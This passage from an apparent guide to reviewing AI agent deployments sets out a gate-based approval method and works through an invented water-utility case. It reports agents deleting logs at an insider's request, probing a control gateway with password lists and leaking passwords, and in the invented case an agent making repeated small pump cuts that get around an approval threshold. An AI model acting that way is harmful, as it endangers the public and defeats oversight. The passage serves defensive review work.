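- A separate rapid review by government agencies produced 18 recommendations, all of which the government accepted on 10 November. One is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time.
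- The government also plans an AI regulator and legislation in 2027.

EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations create no reporting duty and set no start date. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the government did not publish the findings of the rapid review, and Services Australia was one of the agencies that took part. Emails provided to parliament at a senator's request gave a more detailed public account of the agency's own delays. Voluntary disclosure had left out the unread inbox, and that omission may be the most useful lesson for other institutions.

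Courts may force further disclosures. A dozen US states are suing OpenAI over its safety measures, and California's complaint of 17 November cites the Hugging Face breach, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. California alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested highly capable models without proper oversight. A reviewer should treat this as an allegation until a court has examined the evidence.

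### Limits of the incident record

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. But warnings often look clearer in hindsight, so to judge the decision of 27 June fairly, a reviewer would need to know how many similar alerts that month were harmless. If there were 500, stopping the test every time would have been a very different choice from stopping only the one that now appears in the timeline.

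The same problem affects the claim that the review would have exposed these weaknesses. It is easy to match a question to a failure after reading about it. A fairer trial would have reviewers assess several institutions before knowing which would have an incident, then count correct warnings and false alarms. The restart and impossible-task questions need such a trial most, because they came from the incidents themselves.

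Disclosure is also selective. Anthropic found its three incidents by searching its old test runs, and a company that never does this can truthfully say it knows of none. The published cases are a small part of the total. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Many may be trivial, and the number partly reflects how hard the companies are now looking. Judging companies by how many incidents they disclose would therefore penalize the more open ones. The Decoder reported that METR has asked companies to log such cases systematically and open the most serious to independent investigation.

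No one knows how many deployments ran without trouble. Anthropic's figure of 141,006 runs is a rare example of a known total, but it covers one kind of test at one company and can't be used to estimate the incident rate for customer chatbots or dosing agents. None of the accounts reports a death or injury, so for a review of societal-scale risk, these incidents are more like near misses. They show how institutions detect and report a problem, but they are little help in estimating how often one would become a catastrophe.

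Most of the evidence also concerns developers, who run unusually capable models with unusually few safeguards. There is less evidence about ordinary deployers, and it comes largely from companies that sell security products. For example, the security company NordLayer found that an AI coding assistant had sent production passwords to an outside AI service in 10 sessions over three weeks, according to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*. The assistant was meant to check proposed software changes, and the project's instructions had pointed it to a file that held the passwords along with the one credential it needed.

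In that case, the engineer had given a routine instruction, and the assistant could already read more than its task required, so no agent had to escape from anything. A reviewer who checked the assistant's permissions against the live system would have found the passwords before the first session. For a hospital or a water utility, this kind of failure is probably more typical than a coordinated attack by 700 agents, and it is much easier to prevent.

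## From findings to a decision, with a worked review

The reviewer now has a set of pathways, a table of mitigations with an estimate of the remaining risk, and eight ratings of the institution. Averaging a score for each part can hide a gap that makes the deployment unsafe, even though it would be the simplest way to reach a decision. A utility that scores 9 out of 10 for its pathways, 9 for its mitigations and 3 for its institution averages 7, the same as one that scores 7 on everything. If the first utility scored 3 because nobody can stop its system at night, the two shouldn't get the same decision.

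### Gates instead of averages

The review uses gates, and a deployment has to pass all of them. Before applying them, the reviewer adjusts the mitigation table for the institution's weaknesses. If a mitigation depends on people and a factor it relies on is "weak", it drops one verification level. If the factor is "failing" or "not established", the mitigation gets no credit. Then there are two gates:

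1. Every surviving pathway in every applicable category needs at least one tested mitigation that would work in that pathway. One pathway without any is enough to block approval.
2. The upper end of the residual-risk range, added up across all pathways, must fall below a limit that the institution set before the review began.

The adjustment comes first so that the reviewer counts the institution's weaknesses only once.

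This rule is a synthesis that no published standard contains and nobody has tested. The one-level drop is a convention that another reviewer could reasonably change. A deployer could test one weak filter and claim to have passed the first gate. The second gate makes that less useful, because a weak filter barely lowers the estimate.

A harder objection is that a gate can block a system that would have made people safer. If a hospital's night staff miss one emergency a month and an agent would catch most of these, refusing the agent over one untested mitigation could lead to deaths. Usually the best answer is to run the missing test, which may take a day. If no test is possible, the decision-maker could allow a written, temporary exception, but only with evidence that the same kind of harm is more likely without the system than with it.

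The EU Code's Commitment 4, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, has a similar structure for model providers. For each of the Code's four named risks, a provider defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests underestimated it, or someone gets around or switches off the mitigations. The provider then judges each risk and the overall risk, and proceeds only if all are acceptable. If any of them isn't, or soon won't be, the provider must restrict, withhold or recall the model as necessary.

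The second gate uses the Code's preset criteria, safety margin and overall total. Capability tiers are less useful for a deployment because two utilities with the same model would be in the same tier even if only one had given it control of its pumps. The Code also has no rule that reduces the credit for a mitigation when the organization running it is weak.

### Who may accept the risk

Under the Code, providers choose the level of risk they consider acceptable. CSET argues that fixing the criteria in advance keeps them from adjusting their tolerance just before a launch. They can still choose a generous limit at the start, however. CSET also reports that acceptable-risk thresholds have almost never been defined in practice, which leaves companies with wide discretion over the risk they impose on society. A provider that signs the Code must describe whether outsiders, including governments,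 influence its decision to proceed, but it can meet this requirement by reporting that they have no influence.

A utility's managers can accept the risk of losing the utility's money, but it is less clear that they can accept a risk of illness on behalf of residents, who usually can't choose another water supplier. Requiring every resident's consent isn't practical, since one refusal could block anything, including a system that protects everyone else. Residents also rely on the utility's board already to decide how much chlorine to use and which pipes to replace.

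However, boards make those familiar decisions within drinking-water limits that public authorities set, and none of the AI laws described earlier sets a comparable limit for agents. A reasonable arrangement is for the operations director to accept risks below the statutory threshold, and for the board to accept larger ones only within a limit it has already published. Residents and the local health authority should have a chance to object before the board sets that limit. Nobody who votes on the limit should earn a bonus from the launch.

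The agent shouldn't decide this either. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cybersecurity agencies in five countries wrote together, advises that system designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval rather than delegate that decision to the agent.

### Benefits and the risk of not deploying

Refusing a deployment also carries risks, because the people who would do the work instead also miss alarms and make mistakes. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organizations to keep adopting AI to improve their cybersecurity, but to start agents on clearly defined, lower-risk tasks. A reviewer should judge benefits by the same standard as mitigations. If a vendor promises faster responses, the benefit is only "claimed" until someone measures it in a trial.

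The fairest comparison is with the best alternative, which may be ordinary software. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, covers AI in systems that run physical equipment. It advises operators to check whether an established technology would meet their needs before they choose AI. In its fictional example, a company wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and defines success as 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. If conventional monitoring could meet those targets, the extra risk of AI would be hard to justify.

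The reviewer should also assess each function of the deployment separately, because most of the benefit may come from one function and most of the risk from another. If a deployment passes the gates, its benefits help the decision-maker judge whether it is worth the remaining risk. Benefits don't excuse a failed gate, except under the written exception. The six agencies similarly advise organizations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices mature.

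### An invented case: the deployment and its pathways

This case and all its figures are invented. A water utility that serves 1.2 million people, three times as many as in the chlorine example, wants an AI agent to triage alarms, adjust pumps and install software updates. The deployment record follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The agent runs on a commercial model's January release. The vendor gives 14 days' notice of a change. |
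| Instructions | The prompt tells it to rank alarms, keep pressure normal at the lowest electricity cost, and install updates promptly. |
| Tools and permissions | It can silence alarms, set pump speeds at 40 stations and install software on the pump controllers. |
| Data | It reads sensors, alarm logs and messages from suppliers and contractors. |
| Users and their number | It takes requests from 18 operators, 5 engineers and 23 contractor accounts. |
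| Autonomy | It can change a pump's speed by up to 10% at a time without approval. An engineer approves each update. |
| Speed and reversibility | Pumps respond within a minute. Nobody can recall contaminated water that residents have drunk. |
| Links to other systems and agents | Its pump schedule feeds the software that buys electricity. |
| Suppliers | The utility depends on the model vendor, a cloud host and the maker of the pump controllers. |
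| Who can stop it | Any control-room operator can cut its access on any shift. |

Three people map the pathways separately under the six default headings, then combine their results.

| Category | Applies? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons and accidents | No | The agent has no account on the chemical equipment, which refused its login. |
| Cyber offence | Yes | An intruder could use its permission to install software. |
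| Harmful manipulation | No | It cannot message the public. The mail server rejected its attempt. |
| Loss of control | No | The server refused when the reviewer used the agent's account to start copies, create accounts and change permissions. |
| Major accidents and disruption of critical services | Yes | A wrong pump setting could let contaminated water into the pipes. |
| Slow or collective harms | No, for now | No other utility uses this agent, and staff still practise setting the pumps by hand. |

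To keep the case short, only two pathways survive the pathway test.

In the update pathway, an intruder uses a contractor's account to ask the agent to install an "urgent" file on every controller. The file later shuts down the pumps at all 40 stations, cutting off water to homes and hospitals. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar misuse, in which an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

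In January 2026, an intruder broke into the business network of a water utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico and used Anthropic's Claude to explore it, according to *AI in the Breach*, published by the industrial security company Dragos. Claude found a gateway to the control systems and tried lists of passwords on it. The attempts failed, and Dragos saw no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems.

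The pressure pathway starts with a faulty sensor, not an intruder. The sensor sticks at a high pressure reading, so the agent slows a pump by 10%. The reading doesn't change, so the agent slows the pump again. After four cuts, the pump is running about a third slower, although each cut was within the agent's limit. The pressure falls so far that dirty groundwater enters through cracks in the pipes, and hundreds of people become seriously ill.

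### The mitigations and the institution

The utility claims twelve mitigations. Seven are operating, and four of those seven have also passed a test.

| Mitigation | Pathway | Evidence | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check on updates | Update | The controllers rejected all 300 altered files. | Tested |
| Staged installation | Update | In every trial, updates ran at one station for 48 hours before going to the rest. | Tested |
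| An engineer's approval of each update | Update | The log shows 60 approvals in ten minutes. | Operating |
| Offline copies for restoring controllers | Update | A procedure exists, but nobody has tried it. | Documented |
| Training that teaches the model to ignore hidden instructions | Update | The vendor's report covers an earlier version. | Documented |
| Misuse monitoring by the vendor | Update | A salesperson described it. | Claimed |
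| Low-pressure override in the controller | Pressure | It worked in all 50 trials, but it reads the same sensor as the agent. | Tested |
| Operators' power to stop the agent and set pumps by hand | Pressure | Operators succeeded in ten unannounced drills, four of them at night. | Tested |
| Operators' approval of speed changes above 10% | Pressure | The rule is active, but repeated small cuts avoid it. | Operating |
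| Alarms from pressure loggers in the streets | Pressure | They reach the control room without passing through the agent. | Operating |
| Second sensor at each station | Pressure | The chief engineer plans to buy them. | Claimed |
| Plan for telling residents to boil water | Pressure | The plan is three years old. | Documented |

The reviewers rate the eight organizational factors next.

| Factor | Rating | Reason |
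|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop | Sound | Operators on every shift stopped the agent without asking anyone. |
| Independence of the risk function | Weak | The finance director monitors the risk, but her bonus depends partly on the project's savings. |
| Near-miss reporting | Weak | Operators reversed 25 pump commands during the trial and reported 9 of them. |
| Rehearsed incident response | Sound | The utility and the vendor completed a joint drill in January. |
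| Staff able to oversee the system | Weak, for updates | Control-room operators did well in drills, but the engineer spent about ten seconds on each approval. |
| Schedule and competitive pressure | Sound | Managers delayed the launch by six weeks to finish testing. |
| Information security | Weak | Four of the contractor accounts belong to people who have left. |
| Dependence on suppliers | Not established | The vendor wouldn't say how long it will support the January release. |

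The engineer's approval drops from "operating" to "documented" because it depends on people, and staff oversight of updates is weak. The operators' power to stop the agent also depends on people, but it stays at "tested" because the reviewers found the operators' authority and control-room skills sound.

Both pathways pass the first gate. The update pathway has two tested mitigations that would work against an ordinary attacker. The pressure pathway passes only because operators can stop the agent. The low-pressure override did well in its trials, but it can't help here because it acts on the same misleading sensor readings as the agent.

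### The risk estimate and the decision

Before the review, the board published a limit of 1 in 2,500 for the yearly chance that the agent would contribute to more than 50 serious injuries. The board applies a safety margin of two, so the upper end of the reviewers' range must be below 1 in 5,000.

For the update pathway, the reviewers guess that an intruder makes such a request once every 10 to 100 years. They think one intruder in 20 could steal the supplier's signing key, and half of those would delay the shutdown past the 48-hour wait. They cautiously assume every shutdown injures more than 50 people. The yearly risk is then between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 400, and the upper end is more than twelve times the permitted 1 in 5,000.

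The pressure pathway has better data:

1. Maintenance records show three stuck sensors in 12 years, or one every four years.
2. In a simulator, the agent kept cutting the pump speed in 10 of 40 runs, so this should happen about once in 16 years.
3. A hydraulic engineer puts the chance that such an episode makes more than 50 people seriously ill at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Without mitigations, the yearly risk is between 1 in 16,000 and 1 in 1,600.
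4. Ten successful drills are compatible with a failure rate of about a quarter, and the reviewers judge that the true rate is at least 5%.

The residual risk is therefore between 1 in 320,000 and 1 in 6,400 a year, which is within the limit.

The board makes a separate decision on each function:

- **Alarm triage:** approved. The agent may rank alarms but not silence them.
- **Pump control:** approved for 90 days, from 1 March to 29 May. The agent starts at four stations and moves to the other 36 after 30 days if no warning signal has appeared.
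- **Software updates:** refused. The agent may prepare updates, but engineers will install them.

The refusal removes the affordance that the update pathway depends on. Engineers could still install a malicious update, as they could before the agent was introduced, but the deployment no longer adds to that risk.

Approving pump control is the most debatable part. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and controlling a city's pumps is hard to describe that way. CISA advises limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and concludes that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in such settings. A board that followed this advice strictly would refuse pump control even though it passes both gates.

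In a trial, the agent cut the time before an operator saw an urgent alarm from 12 minutes to 2, but that benefit comes entirely from triage. Pump control would save $900,000 a year in electricity, or 75 cents per resident. The board has to decide whether that saving justifies a risk of mass illness of up to 1 in 6,400 a year, and it could reasonably refuse. In this case, it accepts the risk for 90 days and commits the first year's savings to second sensors, which would let the override work when the first sensor sticks.

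### The same case with no authority at night

Now suppose the utility ran all ten drills during the day, and nobody on the eight-hour night shift is allowed to stop the agent. Everything else stays the same.

An average would barely reflect the change. If "sound" earned two points, "weak" one and the other ratings none, the institution's total would fall from 10 to 8 out of 16. The mitigation table would still contain four tested entries, although one of them would now apply only by day.

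Applying the gates leads to a different result, because pump control fails both. Authority to stop is now rated "failing" at night, so the operators' power to stop the agent gets no credit for those hours. The pressure pathway has no other tested mitigation that works, so pump control fails the first gate. It fails the second because the upper end of the range rises to 1 in 3,200. The stop still fails up to a quarter of the time by day and always fails at night, so its failure rate over 24 hours is up to (2/3 × 1/4) + (1/3 × 1), or one half.

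The board therefore refuses pump control and approves only alarm triage. The utility has two quick ways to change that:

- It could give night operators the authority to stop the agent and then run drills on that shift.
- It could program the controllers to refuse the agent's commands at night. They would also need to return every pump to a fixed schedule when the night shift starts, because otherwise a bad setting from the evening could last until morning.

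### Conditions and warning signals

In the original case, the approval comes with conditions. The table gives job titles, but a real review should name people.

| Condition | Owner | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's permission to install software, and confirm that the controllers refuse it | Head of IT | 20 February |
| Remove its ability to silence alarms | Control-room manager | 20 February |
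| Close the four old contractor accounts | Security manager | 20 February |
| Remove the project's savings from the finance director's bonus | Chair of the board | 28 February |
| Get a contract that requires 30 days' notice of model changes and prompt warning of any discovered fault | Head of procurement | 15 March |
| Install second sensors at the first four stations, connect them to the override and test it | Chief engineer | 15 April |

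The first four are due before pump control starts. If the owner of either of the other two misses the date, the agent loses its pump access until the work is done.

The utility also needs signals that show when the estimate is going wrong. CISA advises operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends protocols that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The utility chooses three signals:

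- If a street logger and the agent's sensor disagree by more than 5% for ten minutes, the controllers return to the fixed schedule.
- If an operator takes more than five minutes to stop the agent in a monthly drill, pump control pauses on that shift until the operators pass another drill.
- If operators report fewer than half of the commands they reverse in a month, the internal auditor interviews each shift and the agent gets no further stations.

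The last signal would have gone off during the trial, when operators reported only 36% of reversals. Near-miss reporting therefore has to improve before the agent moves beyond the first four stations.

### When the findings expire

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose listing the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and having the finding lapse or drop to a lower level when those conditions materially change. Under a comparable rule in aviation, an organization that no longer meets the requirements must seek an amendment to its approval.

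They also suggest checking each element about as often as it changes. For the utility, that would mean reviewing governance and safety culture once or twice a year, holding an extra review after a new release or an incident, and automatically and continuously monitoring the agent's configuration.

The EU Code similarly requires a provider to state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. If the provider deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines those reasons, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when the models' capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed.

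The utility applies the same idea to individual findings, so that one change doesn't force it to repeat the whole review.

| Event | What lapses | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates the model | The simulator result and any credit for the vendor's training | The utility repeats the simulator runs before the new version goes live. |
| The agent gets a new tool or permission | Every category the reviewers ruled out because it lacked access | The reviewers repeat the pathway test for those categories. |
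| Use grows, at this utility or elsewhere | The severity estimate and the "no" for slow or collective harms | The reviewers recalculate the harm and ask who else depends on the vendor. |
| An incident or near miss occurs, including at another customer | The level of each mitigation that failed | The affected function stops until the mitigation passes a new test. |
| Experienced operators or a condition's owner leave | The drill results, or that person's condition | New operators complete drills, or the board names a new owner. |

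Deciding which changes are material is hard. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on what should trigger recertification, and they warn auditors against overreacting. If the vendor released a small update every two weeks, reviewing each one in full would mean 26 reviews a year.

The utility can work out a threshold for model updates from its own limit. The upper estimate reaches 1 in 5,000 if the agent follows the stuck sensor in about 32% of simulator runs, up from the original 25%. In a set of 40 runs, that means 13 failures. But a model whose true rate is still 25% would reach 13 failures in about 18% of such sets, so the utility would often suspend the agent unnecessarily. With 400 runs, the threshold is 129 failures, which the same model would reach in fewer than one set in 1,000. Since the simulator is automatic, the longer test is worth the extra computing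 time.

Managers may put off a renewal review when the system seems to be working well, so the utility sets the agent's pump-control credentials to expire at midnight on 29 May. If nobody has renewed the approval by then, the controllers return to the fixed schedule and the operators take over.
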